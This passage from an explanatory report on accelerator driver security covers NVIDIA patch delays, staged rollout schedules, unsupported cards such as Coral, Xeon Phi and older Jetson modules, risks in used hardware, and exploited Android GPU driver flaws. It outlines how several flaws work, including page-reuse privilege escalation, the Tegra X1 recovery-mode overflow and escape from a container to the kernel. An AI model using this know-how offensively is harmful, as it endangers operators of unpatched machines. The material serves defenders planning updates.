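All 11 servers probably lack the fixes described in September's bulletin. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reported on 1 October that R580 had received a fix on Windows in version 582.78. The matching Linux driver is probably newer than 580.173.02, because the operator was already running that version while still asking about the May bulletin. NVIDIA may have put the September fixes into 580.173.02 some weeks before describing them, but the operator should not assume so.

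NVIDIA may have stopped fixing R535, which would leave the four servers on that branch in a worse position. HardverFokusz.hu lists three fixed Windows versions for September, and none succeeds 539.72, the R535 version from May. R535 dates from mid-2023, so the three years of support that NVIDIA promises for a long-term branch would have ended in mid-2026. If NVIDIA has stopped fixing R535, an operator who moved these servers to 535.309.01 after the May bulletin would have had to move them to another branch within about four months. Going straight to R580 would have avoided one round of testing.

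### Whether an isolated network can wait

The operator asked whether its isolated servers needed the May fix. The MITRE record includes a late-May assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA knew of no attacks and judged that attackers could not easily automate one, but it rated the technical impact of a successful attack as total.

Isolation keeps strangers out, but it does not stop an employee who already has an account or a malicious model file that somebody carries in on a disk. If only a handful of trusted engineers use the servers and they check what they bring in, the operator can install the update at the next planned maintenance. If dozens of people share the eight-GPU machines, isolation gives much less protection against this flaw, and the operator should install the update about as quickly as the operator of a shared research cluster would.

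### Why operators wait

Stopping GPU programs for a driver update causes little disruption on a server that answers chatbot requests, because other servers can take over. A large training run is harder to interrupt because hundreds or thousands of servers train one model in sync, and if one stops, the rest have to wait.

Training programs save their state at intervals, so engineers can stop a run just after a save, install an update and resume the run later. If saving, updating, restarting and reloading took one hour every 13 weeks, the run would lose about 0.05% of its time. The bigger worry is that the run will behave differently after the update. It may be slower or crash more often, and engineers then have to find out whether the driver, the hardware or their own code is responsible.

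A fixed driver can still disrupt AI work. The fixed R595 driver from April, for example, had a bug on Blackwell GPUs that could make AI programs fail intermittently. The driver incorrectly set up some descriptions of data in memory when the underlying memory was smaller than 128 kilobytes. NVIDIA published a workaround, but programmers had to add it to their own code.

The driver also has to match the software and firmware around it. For 580.159.03, an operator has to check at least the following:

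- **Board firmware:** some Hopper GPUs need version 96.00.68.00 or newer, as described above.
- **Fabric Manager**, which manages the switches that connect the GPUs in larger servers, has a release with the same number as the driver, and the two have to match.
- **Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)**, NVIDIA's monitoring tool, must be version 4.3 or newer.
- **NVIDIA's diagnostic program** must be version 580.159 or newer. Releases up to 580.126.12 do not work with this driver.
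- **CUDA:** programs built with an older version of CUDA normally run on a newer driver. A program built with a newer version may not run on an older driver, which matters if the operator later has to go back.

A single driver update can thus turn into five updates, some of which a different team may be responsible for.

Certification adds to the delay. Companies that sell servers or specialised software test each driver with their own products, and many customers wait for the result so that they don't lose support. Dassault Systèmes, which makes engineering design software, had certified drivers for NVIDIA's January 2026 bulletin by 10 February, 13 days after NVIDIA published it, according to the company's *January 2026* (2026). Its *July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) is dated 3 September, at least 34 days after the July bulletin, and lists the fixed driver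 only as "compatible". These notices concern workstations and virtual desktops, so they give only a rough idea of the delay on AI servers.

Dell also releases updates on its own schedule. Dell's *DSA-2026-169* (2026), a notice for its personal computers, covers five of the May flaws and lists a release date for each update, though it can list an expected month if the update is not ready. Customers who install only Dell's updates therefore wait for both companies.

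On an isolated network, someone also has to download the update on a connected computer, check that it is genuine, copy it to a disk and take it through the company's approval process. If they forget a matching component, they have to start again. According to the release notes for 580.159.03, anyone who manually installed one particular Fabric Manager package, version 580.65.06, on a system like RHEL without using NVIDIA's online package repository has to remove it by hand before updating. Isolated RHEL servers cannot use the online repository, so their administrators need to check for this package.

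### A staged rollout, step by step

Operators limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few servers first. For the 11 servers above, a staged rollout of the May fix could go as follows:

1. The operator records the driver, board firmware, operating system and main users of every server, and marks the eight servers that lack the fix.
2. It chooses one target version and reads the release notes. Here 580.173.02 is the obvious choice, because three of the servers already run it.
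3. It tests this version on each kind of GPU that has not run it yet, which leaves the L4 and the H100 NVL. The test runs the company's real models for a day or more and compares speed, errors and results with those from the old driver. It also watches the server's disks and remote access.
4. It updates one L4 server in normal service and leaves it alone for several days. Engineers call such a server a canary.
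5. It updates the remaining servers in groups, or waves. The scheduling software stops sending new work to a server, and running jobs finish or save their state. The operator then installs the driver and restarts the machine. Before the server takes work again, a script checks the driver version, the GSP firmware version and the number of working GPUs.
6. If errors rise above a limit that the operator set beforehand, it stops the rollout and puts the old driver back on the affected servers. It needs to have kept the old installation files for this, along with the old versions of any matching components.
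7. It goes back for servers that missed their wave because they were busy, broken or switched off.

The last step is easy to neglect. The server running 535.129.03, the oldest driver on the list, may have been skipped several times.

In a large training cluster, update waves have to be scheduled around the training jobs. Engineers avoid mixing driver versions within one run because that makes faults harder to trace. They can update all the servers between two runs or at a planned pause. They can also keep some spare servers, update those first and move whole jobs onto them. This shortens the pause but leaves expensive hardware idle some of the time.

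When an operator installs an update in waves, the servers most exposed to attack should get the fix early, but the first servers to try a new driver should be ones the operator can do without for a day. OSG (2026) recommends starting with shared GPU systems and machines that run untrusted programs. An operator can largely satisfy both aims by testing the update on a few unimportant servers, called canaries, and then updating the shared systems in the first full wave.

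### How long the average server waits

The waiting time depends on when the rollout starts, how many waves there are and how far apart they are.

**Example – ten weekly waves**

If an operator tests a driver fix for two weeks and then updates its fleet in ten equal weekly waves, the first tenth of the servers gets the fix two weeks after its release and the last tenth gets it after 11 weeks. The average wait is (2 + 11) / 2 = 6.5 weeks.

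If NVIDIA released fixes every 13 weeks, the average server would spend half its time without the latest ones. The whole fleet would be up to date for only the last two weeks of each cycle.

Other schedules can shorten the wait considerably:

| Schedule | Share of servers in first wave | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal waves, starting after 2 weeks | 10% | 6.5 weeks | 11 weeks |
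| Ten equal waves, starting after 1 week | 10% | 5.5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Five equal waves, starting after 2 weeks | 20% | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Five growing waves (1%, 4%, 15%, 30%, 50%), starting after 2 weeks | 1% | 5.2 weeks | 6 weeks |

Halving the number of waves saves more time than halving the test period. The growing waves are also safer at the start than the ten equal ones, since a serious fault would reach 1% of the servers instead of 10%. But the operator has to update half of its fleet in the final week, which may be too much for a company with little spare capacity.

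The 13-week cycle matches NVIDIA's promise of quarterly fixes, but the three bulletins in 2026 came about 16 and 19 weeks apart. If an operator updated its servers in ten equal waves, the average server would have lacked the latest fixes for 41% of the first gap and 34% of the second.

The delay also depends on whether the operator starts testing when the fixes are released or waits for the bulletin. NVIDIA released the May fixes 20 days before the bulletin. An operator that started testing at release would have updated its average server less than four weeks after the bulletin. One that waited would have done so 6.5 weeks after the bulletin, or more than nine weeks after the release.

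Averages understate the danger of the last waves. An attacker needs only one vulnerable server to get in, and working attacks become more likely each week after the release, especially now that AI can help write them. A fleet with a tolerable average can still have a tenth of its servers open to attack in week ten. For an urgent flaw, the operator should therefore shorten the whole schedule and accept a higher risk of faults.

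### When the update itself is faulty

Updates sometimes cause problems themselves. NVIDIA released version 621.14 of its driver for GeForce gaming cards on 4 November 2026. On some Windows computers, a background service in this driver continuously wrote log data to the disk, according to CNews' *Расслабились без Хуанга* (2026). One user measured about 3 gigabytes an hour and another up to 30. With the next version, 621.24, released on 12 November, the rate sometimes exceeded 70 gigabytes an hour.

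Writing data wears out solid-state disks, and CNews warns that the driver could wear out even a durable one within months. That seems too pessimistic for most users. Manufacturers typically rate a 1-terabyte consumer disk for about 600 terabytes of writes, which would take more than two years to reach at a constant 30 gigabytes an hour, or about one year at 70. The fault was still serious because it could also slow games and freeze the computer.

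NVIDIA had no fix when CNews reported the problem. Stopping the service and deleting the log helped only temporarily, and the advice was to go back to an older driver. However, an older driver can bring back flaws that were since fixed. In the newest branch with a September fix, the first safe Windows version was 616.56, so users could not safely go back further than that.

After installing 616.56, some users could not create virtual displays, and some remote desktop sessions showed only a black screen. Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、最新ドライバ公開直後に不具合修正版「Hotfix Driver 616.86」リリース* (2026) reports that NVIDIA issued a corrected driver, 616.86, on 4 September. This was almost four weeks before the September bulletin named 616.56 as a security fix. Anyone who waited for the bulletin could install the corrected driver straight away, while those who updated early may have lost remote access to a machine.

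Both cases concern Windows drivers, and most AI servers run Linux, but they still show that a test should cover more than the speed of a model. A speed test alone would miss a driver that floods the disk or blocks remote access, though anyone who checked for either fault would find it within hours. The cases also support a short wait before a wide rollout, because early users find many faults in the first days, but they give no reason to wait for months, as the financial company did.

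### What outsiders can measure

Few operators publish how quickly they install updates, so outsiders have to rely on what they can find on the internet. Michael Katchinskiy and colleagues at Lava searched for servers running DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA program that sends readings such as GPU temperature, memory use and errors to monitoring systems. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that four scans between March and May 2026 found more than 2,000 servers that let anyone see these readings without a password. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and contained more than 12,000 GPUs, including H100s, H200s and B300s, worth an estimated $100 million.

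The researchers also found a flaw, CVE-2026-47483, with a severity score of 8.2. About a quarter of the exposed servers offered debugging pages meant for programmers. An attacker could flood these pages with requests until the monitoring program ran out of memory and crashed, which could also slow AI work on the same server. NVIDIA published a bulletin on 28 July, and version 4.8.2 of DCGM Exporter fixes the flaw. The exporter is updated separately from the GPU driver, so operators who have installed the newest driver on every server can still be vulnerable.

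A separate program, Node Exporter, exposed more version information. The researchers found 12,096 public hosts where it reported details of NVIDIA network adapters, including firmware versions. Some hosts also revealed their kernel version and details of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. One could be identified as a Dell XE9680, the same model as the eight-H100 server in the forum post. An attacker who knows the exact versions can look up known flaws instead of trying attacks at random.

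None of this measures how well operators install GPU driver updates. Help Net Security gives no GPU driver versions, and the firmware versions are for network adapters and servers. The scans also ended two months before NVIDIA's July bulletin, so they cannot show how many operators installed the exporter fix.

The sample is also unusual. The 12,000 GPUs in the scan equal less than 0.1% of AI chips shipped, and some are gaming cards. Operators who leave monitoring open to the internet may also be less careful with updates. Many of these operators are customers of cloud providers. Customers had set up all 71 of the exposed DCGM Exporter servers at Voltage Park, which rents out GPUs, so the servers' settings are little evidence of how the company handles its own maintenance.

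Repeated scans could measure the patch gap for some firmware. If a host showed one adapter version in March and a newer one in May, researchers could compare those dates with the vendor's release date. DCGM Exporter also gives each GPU's unique identifier, which would let them recognise a server even if its internet address had changed. They would still see only servers left open to the internet, so they would miss a network like the financial company's.

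## Accelerators that no longer receive updates

Vendors stop making fixes for accelerators while many of the cards still work, which leaves operators with no new fixes to install. In Dark Reading's *Nvidia Patches High-Severity Flaws in GPU Drivers*, the security consultant John Bambenek says that hardware always lasts longer than its manufacturers want. The article also warns that administrators often ignore older server GPUs, which makes these cards easy targets.

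### How support ends

Vendors usually end support for a chip in stages. They first stop adding features, then release only security fixes for a few years, and finally stop releasing updates. The chip keeps working throughout, so an owner who does not follow the vendor's announcements may not notice that support has ended.

NVIDIA's Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations now get only security fixes. They include the GTX 900 and GTX 10 gaming cards and the V100, a 2017 data-centre card that many laboratories used to train models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia starts phasing out Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs* reported that CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, would get no new features for these chips. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, can no longer build programs for them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia confirms end of Game Ready driver support*, NVIDIA planned to release the last full gaming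 driver in October 2025 and then quarterly security updates for three years.

The older Kepler generation has already lost all support. Its last driver branch was R470, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA to End Support of Kepler GPUs with R470 Drivers*, which cites NVIDIA's data-centre documentation. NVIDIA's *GeForce Security Update Driver* gives the support dates for Kepler desktop cards.

| Generation | First sold | Full gaming drivers until | Security fixes until |
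|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler | 2012 | October 2021 | September 2024 |
| Maxwell | 2014 | October 2025 | October 2028 |
| Pascal | 2016 | October 2025 | October 2028 |
| Volta | 2017 | October 2025 | October 2028 |

These are long periods for consumer hardware, and NVIDIA described its support as "well beyond industry norms", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA is ending support for its GTX 10-, 9- and 7-series GPUs*. But many cards will probably still be in use after support ends. When NVIDIA announced the change, GTX 10 cards alone were in 6.65% of the machines in a survey by the games shop Steam, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Extends Windows 10 Driver Support For Some GPUs*.

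NVIDIA announced the 2028 date for GeForce gaming cards. Its September 2026 security driver for Windows also covers the V100, but a company that runs V100s on Linux should check how long NVIDIA will maintain R580, the last driver branch that supports them.

Product names can mislead owners about which cards still get fixes. Gizchina's *NVIDIA Delivers Massive Security Patch for Older Graphics Cards* (2026) reports that September's driver covers cards from the GTX 700 series onwards. But NVIDIA lists only three desktop cards from that series as still supported after it ended support for Kepler: the GTX 745, 750 and 750 Ti. Its list of Kepler cards includes most of the others, from the GT 710 to the GTX 780 Ti. A GTX 780 owner who reads the article could wrongly conclude that the card is safe.

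### What an unsupported Kepler card may carry

NVIDIA released 582.78, its September driver for the older chips, about a year after it stopped adding features for them. The driver probably fixes fewer than 98 flaws. Gizchina reports 114, but that is the total for NVIDIA's whole September bulletin. Only 98 of those are in the driver itself, and some of the 98 probably affect only Linux or newer chips. Even so, NVIDIA is still finding many flaws in old code.

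Kepler owners got none of these fixes. Their R470 driver dates from 2021, and the newer branches were developed from the same code, so R470 almost certainly has some of the flaws too. The exact number is unknown because NVIDIA no longer fixes R470.

**Example – estimating the flaws on a Kepler card**

The bulletins of May and September 2026 listed 111 flaws in the driver, 71 of them rated high. If a tenth of these exist in R470 and an attacker can reach them on a Kepler card, the card has about 11 flaws, seven of them rated high. If the share is half, it has about 55, with 35 rated high. Neither estimate includes flaws from other bulletins published after September 2024.

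The lower estimate is more plausible because R470 lacks the functions NVIDIA has added since 2021, and Kepler cards have no GSP, so flaws in GSP firmware cannot affect them. But the true figure is unlikely to be zero. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Kepler GPUs Get Security Updated In GeForce 473.47 WHQL Driver* reports that a single security release, issued while NVIDIA still maintained the Kepler driver, fixed several flaws with severity scores of up to 8.5.

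R470 no longer changes, so it gains no new flaws. But flaws that attackers find by studying driver security updates for Pascal cards or the V100 may also exist in R470, where NVIDIA will not fix them.

### Google's Coral cards

Coral is a Google product line built around the Edge TPU, a small accelerator that runs simple models, such as those that recognise people in camera images. Google sold the Edge TPU as a USB device and as cards that plug into a computer's internal slots. The cards need a kernel driver called Gasket.

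Gasket entered the Linux kernel's area for unfinished drivers in 2018. In March 2021, Kroah-Hartman (2021), a senior kernel developer, proposed deleting it because nobody had made the improvements it needed, and a Google engineer agreed. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'staging-5.13-rc1'* records that nobody wanted to maintain the driver any longer.

But it still had users. Kiszka, an engineer at Siemens, was installing the driver by hand from another source and asked what the hardware's maker planned to do. Kroah-Hartman asked in reply who the maker was and why its copy of the driver had never reached the kernel. He also asked why the device needed its own kernel driver, since Linux can let ordinary programs control some kinds of hardware.

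Google kept its copy of the driver on GitHub. Kernel developers often change the internal functions that such a driver calls, and it then fails to compile until someone adapts it. Google accepted one such repair in April 2024, according to *Package Details* (2023) by mjc506, a volunteer who packages the driver for Arch Linux. By November, mjc506 had to patch it again. In August 2025, another volunteer, feranick, offered Google changes for kernel 6.13 and later in *Update for Kernel 6.13+* (2025). Google never merged them, and on 18 April 2026 it made the repository read-only.

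Volunteers now maintain their own copies of the driver. One of them, feranick, publishes ready-to-install packages. The developers of Frigate, a popular program for home security cameras, replaced their links to Google's instructions with links to another volunteer's tool (*Update coral docs / links*). They also stopped recommending Coral for most new installations.

Most users can move to newer kernels as long as these volunteers keep updating the driver. Several people reported that feranick's package worked on kernel 6.14, though another could not get it to work on 6.12.58, a long-term support kernel. Some users have installed an older operating system instead. A commenter on Jeff Geerling's blog, which covers small computers, replaced Debian 12 with Debian 10 to make a card work. Debian's free long-term support for version 10 ended in June 2024, so anyone still doing this is running an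 abandoned driver on an operating system that no longer gets free fixes.

The volunteers' work keeps the driver running but does not necessarily keep it secure. feranick's three changes remove or replace outdated calls and adapt one line to a new syntax, but none repairs a security flaw. Users also have to trust the volunteer, because the driver runs with the kernel's full privileges. In one user's installation log, the computer compiled the driver and signed it with its own key. This signature lets the driver load on a machine that accepts only signed drivers, but it is not evidence that the code is safe.

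CertiK's *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model* describes two flaws in the way Android communicates with a related chip, Google's EdgeTPU. Google included both in its June 2026 bulletin, one rated high and the other critical. They may not exist in Coral's Linux driver, but if somebody found a similar flaw there, a volunteer would have to write the fix and users would have to find it.

Google offers no direct replacement. Its newer Coral NPU is an open chip design that other companies can build into their products. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, once partners release chips based on this design, existing Coral models should run on them with little or no conversion.

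### Intel's Xeon Phi

Intel's Xeon Phi is an accelerator with many ordinary Intel processor cores on one card. The first generation has up to 16 gigabytes of memory and runs its own small Linux system. The host needs Intel's MPSS software package, which includes a kernel driver. Intel (2018) tested this package only with specific versions of each operating system.

According to Keijser's *Intel Xeon Phi (KNC) MPSS software and kernel modules for CentOS 7&8*, Intel dropped support for the first generation of Xeon Phi in 2019. The official package works with Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 only up to version 7.4, released in 2017. Newer versions of the operating system were already out when Intel published its last two releases, but Intel limited those releases to critical problems and security fixes and did not add support for the newer versions. An owner who followed Intel's instructions would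 therefore have had up-to-date card software on an outdated kernel. Keijser compared the driver's source code across the last three releases and found no differences, so any security fixes must have been in other parts of the package.

Keijser has adapted the driver to later versions of CentOS 7, to CentOS 8 and to Ubuntu 18, mainly to keep using a few cards of his own. He cannot do the same for the second-generation card because he does not have one. His patches help less than they did in 2019 because free support for all three operating systems has ended. The CentOS 8 version may work on AlmaLinux 8, a close copy of CentOS 8 that will get security fixes until 2029, but an owner would have to test this.

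The Linux kernel once had its own separate Xeon Phi drivers. Dutt (2020), an Intel engineer, told the kernel developers that Intel had added them mainly to prepare for a later generation that it never shipped, and that it knew of no customers who used them. The developers deleted the drivers in version 5.10. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'char-misc-5.10-rc2'* describes the drivers' use of DMA as "interesting" and notes that security specialists had begun to ask about problems in the code. These doubts may not apply to the MPSS driver, but that driver has had far less outside scrutiny since Intel left.

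Support in other software is disappearing too. Tom's Hardware's *Intel throws in the towel* reports that version 19 of the LLVM/Clang compiler dropped support for the later Xeon Phi models. The molecular simulation program GROMACS removed its remaining support in 2026, according to its *Removed functionality* page. Owners who keep using these chips may therefore need old compilers and scientific programs as well as an old kernel.

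### Jetson modules and the Tegra X1 flaw

NVIDIA's Jetson modules are small computers for robots, drones and cameras. The CPU and GPU share one chip, and NVIDIA supplies the kernel, drivers and boot firmware together as Jetson Linux. When NVIDIA stops updating Jetson Linux for a module, all three stop receiving fixes from the company.

NVIDIA's latest Jetson bulletin, of 24 November 2026, covers the Xavier, Orin and Thor series and a related industrial product, IGX Thor. It lists one critical flaw, eight high-severity flaws and one medium-severity flaw, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026). The critical flaw, CVE-2026-65135, has a score of 9.8. It lets video-processing software write past the end of a block of memory, which may let an attacker run code. A score this high normally means that an attacker can use the flaw over a network without an account,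 so it is a serious problem for a device that handles video from outside.

The bulletin does not list the original Nano, the TX1 or the TX2. NVIDIA may have left these modules out because the flaws do not affect them or because it no longer supports them, so a missing entry is not evidence of safety. The last software line for all three, JetPack 4, uses Linux 4.9, which the kernel's developers stopped maintaining in January 2023. In a February 2025 bulletin, NVIDIA warned that a flaw also affected earlier software branches and told users to move to the latest one, but owners of the oldest modules have no later branch to move to.

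Newer modules can also be hard to keep up to date. NVIDIA's *JetPack releases with Security Fixes* announced version 36.4.7 of Jetson Linux, which fixed two flaws but caused camera problems for some users. NVIDIA told those users to go back to 36.4.4, which lacks the fixes. Until NVIDIA solved the problem, affected companies whose robots depend on cameras could not install the fixes without disrupting their robots.

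The Tegra X1 chip in the TX1 and the original Nano can have a flaw that no update can fix, because it is in boot code built into the silicon. Researchers found the flaw in Nintendo's Switch games console, which uses the same chip, and published it in April 2018 as CVE-2018-6242. The boot code has a recovery mode that accepts data over USB, so that a manufacturer can repair a device whose software no longer starts. The code does not properly check the length of some of this data, so an attacker can overwrite memory and run a program before the chip has checked any signature.

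The attacker needs physical access to the device, so the flaw matters most for cameras and robots in public places. A program started through this flaw controls everything the chip loads afterwards. It can copy the models and passwords on the device, or change files that the normal software will later trust. Restarting the device removes the program from memory but does not undo those changes. NVIDIA could correct the boot code only in chips that had not left the factory, as it did for later Switch consoles. An owner may therefore be unable to tell from a module's name whether a particular chip is vulnerable.

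On many Jetson devices, the flaw makes little difference. The chip checks signatures at start-up only if the device's manufacturer has turned this protection on, and many never do. Anyone who can reach the USB port of an unprotected device can replace its software in the normal way, without exploiting a flaw.

A boot flaw outside the silicon is easier to fix. NIST's *CVE-2026-24154* describes one in the Xavier, Orin and Thor series. An attacker, who would also need physical access, could insert false start-up options through a set of files that Linux loads early. Because these files are in ordinary storage, NVIDIA can replace them with an update.

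### How an old card endangers the rest of the machine

An unmaintained driver is dangerous even if the accelerator isn't used for anything important. Linux normally loads the driver when it finds the card, and any program with permission to open the device can then send requests to the driver. One user's setup for a Coral card, posted in the discussion of feranick's changes, limits this permission to members of one group. This blocks other accounts from using the driver, but the program that uses the card still needs access.

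**Example – from a camera program to the host**

Frigate runs in a container, and its setup instructions for an internal Coral card include making the card available inside that container. Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in Frigate's video processing to take over the program. The container should keep the attacker away from the rest of the computer, but it shares the host's kernel. If the Coral driver also has a flaw, the attacker can use it to take over the kernel, and with it every other program and file on the machine.

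An operating system kept on an old version to support an accelerator's driver is usually a greater danger than the driver itself. An attacker who wants to exploit a Coral or Xeon Phi driver has to study unusual code that few machines run. An old kernel has years of published flaws, some with ready-made exploits that work even if the attacker does not know the machine contains an accelerator. Keeping a server on an old kernel for one card therefore exposes everything else on that server.

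An attacker who controls the card can also try to reach the host through DMA, by making the card read or write the host's memory. This is a particular concern with a Xeon Phi, because an attacker could take over the card's own Linux system, which also no longer gets fixes. The IOMMU can block most DMA attacks, but the administrator of an older server should check that it is on.

### Choosing what to do with an old accelerator

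Owners have several options, and can combine some of them.

| Option | What it protects against | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the machine on an isolated network | Attacks from the internet | Attacks by people with accounts, or through files they bring in | Moving data and software by hand |
| Run the card in a virtual machine with an old kernel | Many attacks on the host through the old kernel or driver | The virtual machine is still vulnerable, and the host relies on the IOMMU | Setting up and maintaining two systems |
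| Use a volunteer's driver on a current kernel | Known flaws in the old operating system | Unknown flaws in the driver | Testing after each kernel update |
| Uninstall the driver and take out the card | Attacks through the card or its driver | Other flaws in the machine | Losing the accelerator |
| Replace the accelerator | The old driver and the need for an old kernel | Flaws in the new product, until its own support ends | The purchase, and adapting the software |

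OSnews mentions a virtual machine as a way to keep using a Xeon Phi. Running an old kernel only there is much safer than running the whole server on it, provided the virtual machine holds nothing else of value. The owner should also cut the virtual machine off from the internet.

Owners removing a driver should uninstall its package, because a stopped driver may load again at the next restart. The Coral package also rebuilds its driver for newly installed kernels. Taking out the card as well prevents the operating system from loading another driver for it.

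The USB version of the Coral is a good alternative to an internal card in a home camera system, if the owner can get one. According to Frigate, it needs no driver on the host, but it lacks the other versions' automatic protection against overheating. Its control code runs as an ordinary program, so a flaw in that code does not immediately give an attacker control of the kernel. Owners who keep the internal card should use a volunteer's driver on a supported kernel rather than go back to an old operating system.

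A Xeon Phi is rarely worth keeping for everyday work. A used card costs about $50, according to OSnews, but running the 5110P model at its rated 225 watts for a year would use 1,971 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $300 at 15 cents each. A newer accelerator could do the same work with much less power. The main reason to keep the card is to run a scientific program that nobody can afford to rewrite, and in that case the isolated virtual machine is a reasonable choice.

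Power savings matter less for small devices. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2, which in its 15-watt mode matches its predecessor's performance with 40% less power. The predecessor must therefore need about 25 watts for the same work. Saving 10 watts all year would reduce the electricity bill by only about $13 at the same electricity price. The new module has the same shape as its predecessor, so an Orin Nano should be fairly easy to replace. Replacing an original Nano or a TX2 takes more work, because programs written for JetPack 4 need adapting and testing, and the new module may need a new circuit board to connect it to the robot's other parts. For a company with hundreds of robots, this work could easily cost more than the modules.

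In December 2026, V100 owners have about 22 months until October 2028, which is enough time to test a replacement and move programs to it, if NVIDIA also keeps to that date for the V100. Owners who wait until the last fix will have to do this work while attackers may already be studying flaws that NVIDIA will not repair. Owners should set a date to retire the cards before support ends, and buy more V100s only if they can replace those by that date too.

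### Buying and selling used accelerators

Large organisations often resell their old accelerators when they replace them. A low price makes an unsupported card attractive to students and hobbyists, who may have no spare machine to isolate it on. Buyers can compare cards by dividing the price by the months of support that remain. For example, if a used V100 cost $440 in December 2026, the buyer would pay $20 for each month of support until October 2028, and a more expensive card with five years of support left could be better value.

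The card's firmware may also differ from what the manufacturer installed. Some cryptocurrency miners changed the firmware of graphics cards to make them run faster or use less power, and some sellers have altered firmware so that software identifies a cheap card as a more expensive one. These changes are more likely than espionage, but a malicious seller could also alter firmware to spy on the buyer. Older cards are easier to alter. Hobbyists could edit the firmware of Kepler cards with freely available tools, while NVIDIA's later chips check signatures on more of their firmware.

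Malicious firmware on a card can affect the host before the driver loads. Many graphics cards store a small program that the host's processor runs at start-up, before the operating system, to make the screen work. With Secure Boot on, a modern computer runs this program only if it has a signature the computer trusts. An old server may lack Secure Boot, or its owner may have turned it off to make the old card work.

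Buyers can reduce the danger by first testing the card in a spare machine with Secure Boot and the IOMMU on, and by reinstalling the manufacturer's firmware if they can find the exact file. A version number is weak evidence that the firmware is genuine, because the firmware may supply that number. Reinstalling is also less certain to work if the existing firmware takes part in it. For important work, buyers should choose a new card or one whose seller can explain where it came from.

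Selling an accelerator can also expose the seller's data. The main memory of a GPU loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but a Jetson device usually has permanent storage, which can contain models, recordings and network passwords. The seller has to erase or destroy this storage.

Erasing one device may not be enough if an organisation set up many devices by copying the same disk. NIST's *CVE-2026-24148* describes a flaw in the Xavier and Orin series that could reveal encrypted data on devices that share a machine ID, a number that normally identifies one installation of Linux. Copying a disk can copy this number. If a company sold one vulnerable robot without erasing it, the buyer might be able to use its data against the robots the company kept. The company should update all its devices and give each one its own machine ID before selling any.

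## Attacks on phone GPU drivers and the delay before fixes arrive

The clearest public record of attacks on accelerator drivers comes from Android phones. Most of these phones have either a Mali GPU, designed by Arm, or an Adreno GPU, designed by Qualcomm. In 2021, researchers caught attackers using seven Android zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Five of the seven were in GPU drivers, according to GitHub's *Pwning the all Google phone with a non-Google bug* (2023).

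### Why attackers choose the GPU driver

Android runs each app in a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' data and from most of the phone's drivers. The GPU driver is an exception because almost every app has to draw on the screen. A malicious app can therefore send requests to the driver from inside the sandbox. The driver runs in the kernel, so a flaw there can give the app control of the whole phone. The same flaw can affect many phone models because they use the same family of GPUs. According to GitHub, the Pixel 6 series and the international versions of Samsung's S series up to the S21 all use Mali GPUs.

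Attackers can sometimes reach the driver through a web page, because browsers also use the GPU. For example, CVE-2025-27038 is a flaw that corrupts memory when Chrome draws graphics through an Adreno driver. It is in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used.

The driver's work is also easy to get wrong. The app, the processor and the GPU share memory so that the phone does not have to copy every image, and the driver must track which of them may use each page of memory.

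**Example – a page that an app can still reach**

Suppose an app gives back a page of memory, and the driver returns the page to the kernel without removing the app's access to it. If the kernel then reuses the page to store page tables, the app can change those tables and give itself access to everything on the phone.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, found five Mali flaws in 2022. Three of them left an app with this kind of access, according to Beer (2022).

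### A Mali flaw and an Adreno flaw

CVE-2022-22706, a flaw in the Mali driver, let an app write to memory pages it was only allowed to read. Programs often share read-only pages, so an attacker who changes one may be able to change what a more privileged program does. Beer mentions an attack on Google's Pixel 6 that used this flaw. Arm issued its notice on 6 January 2022, and Google disclosed the flaw in March under a second identifier, CVE-2021-39793. Anyone who searched for only one identifier could have missed notices that used the other.

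Samsung took much longer to deliver the fix. In March 2023, Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers and spyware companies, reported that attackers had used the flaw against Samsung phones in December 2022. At the time of the attacks, Arm's fix was 11 months old, but Samsung's latest software still lacked it.

The Adreno flaw CVE-2025-21479 is a failure to check permissions. GPUs accept some commands from apps and reserve others for the kernel driver. On the affected chips, a certain sequence of commands made part of the GPU carry out reserved commands from an app, which corrupted memory. Qualcomm's *June 2025 Security Bulletin* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 and lists dozens of affected chips, from the cheap Snapdragon 460 to the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. NVIDIA's GPUs also accept commands from programs without the kernel driver checking them, so a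 similar mistake there could be just as serious.

Qualcomm disclosed two more exploited Adreno flaws at the same time, CVE-2025-21480 and CVE-2025-27038, the Chrome flaw. CVE-2025-21480 has the same description as CVE-2025-21479, but Qualcomm lists it under graphics for Windows.

Qualcomm received the report of CVE-2025-21479 through Google's Android security team on 24 January 2025. It notified its customers ten days later, but phone makers did not get the patches until May. On 2 June, Qualcomm disclosed the flaw and said that Google's Threat Analysis Group had seen signs of "limited, targeted exploitation". SecurityWeek, a security news site, took this phrase to suggest commercial spyware. Neither company published details of the attacks, so the number of victims is unknown.

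CISA added the flaw to its list on 3 June and gave US civilian agencies until 24 June to deal with it. But Google did not include the fix in its general Android update until August. An agency whose phone maker waited for that update could not have met the deadline by updating. CISA tells agencies to stop using a product if no remedy is available.

### The nearest case for a neural processor

The closest documented case is CVE-2024-43047, a use-after-free in the software for Qualcomm's digital signal processor (DSP), which handles sound, images and other streams of data. Qualcomm developed its neural processor from this DSP, and programs reach both through the same kernel driver. The US agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 8 October 2024, according to YMS360's copy of the list, *Full CISA KEV catalog*.

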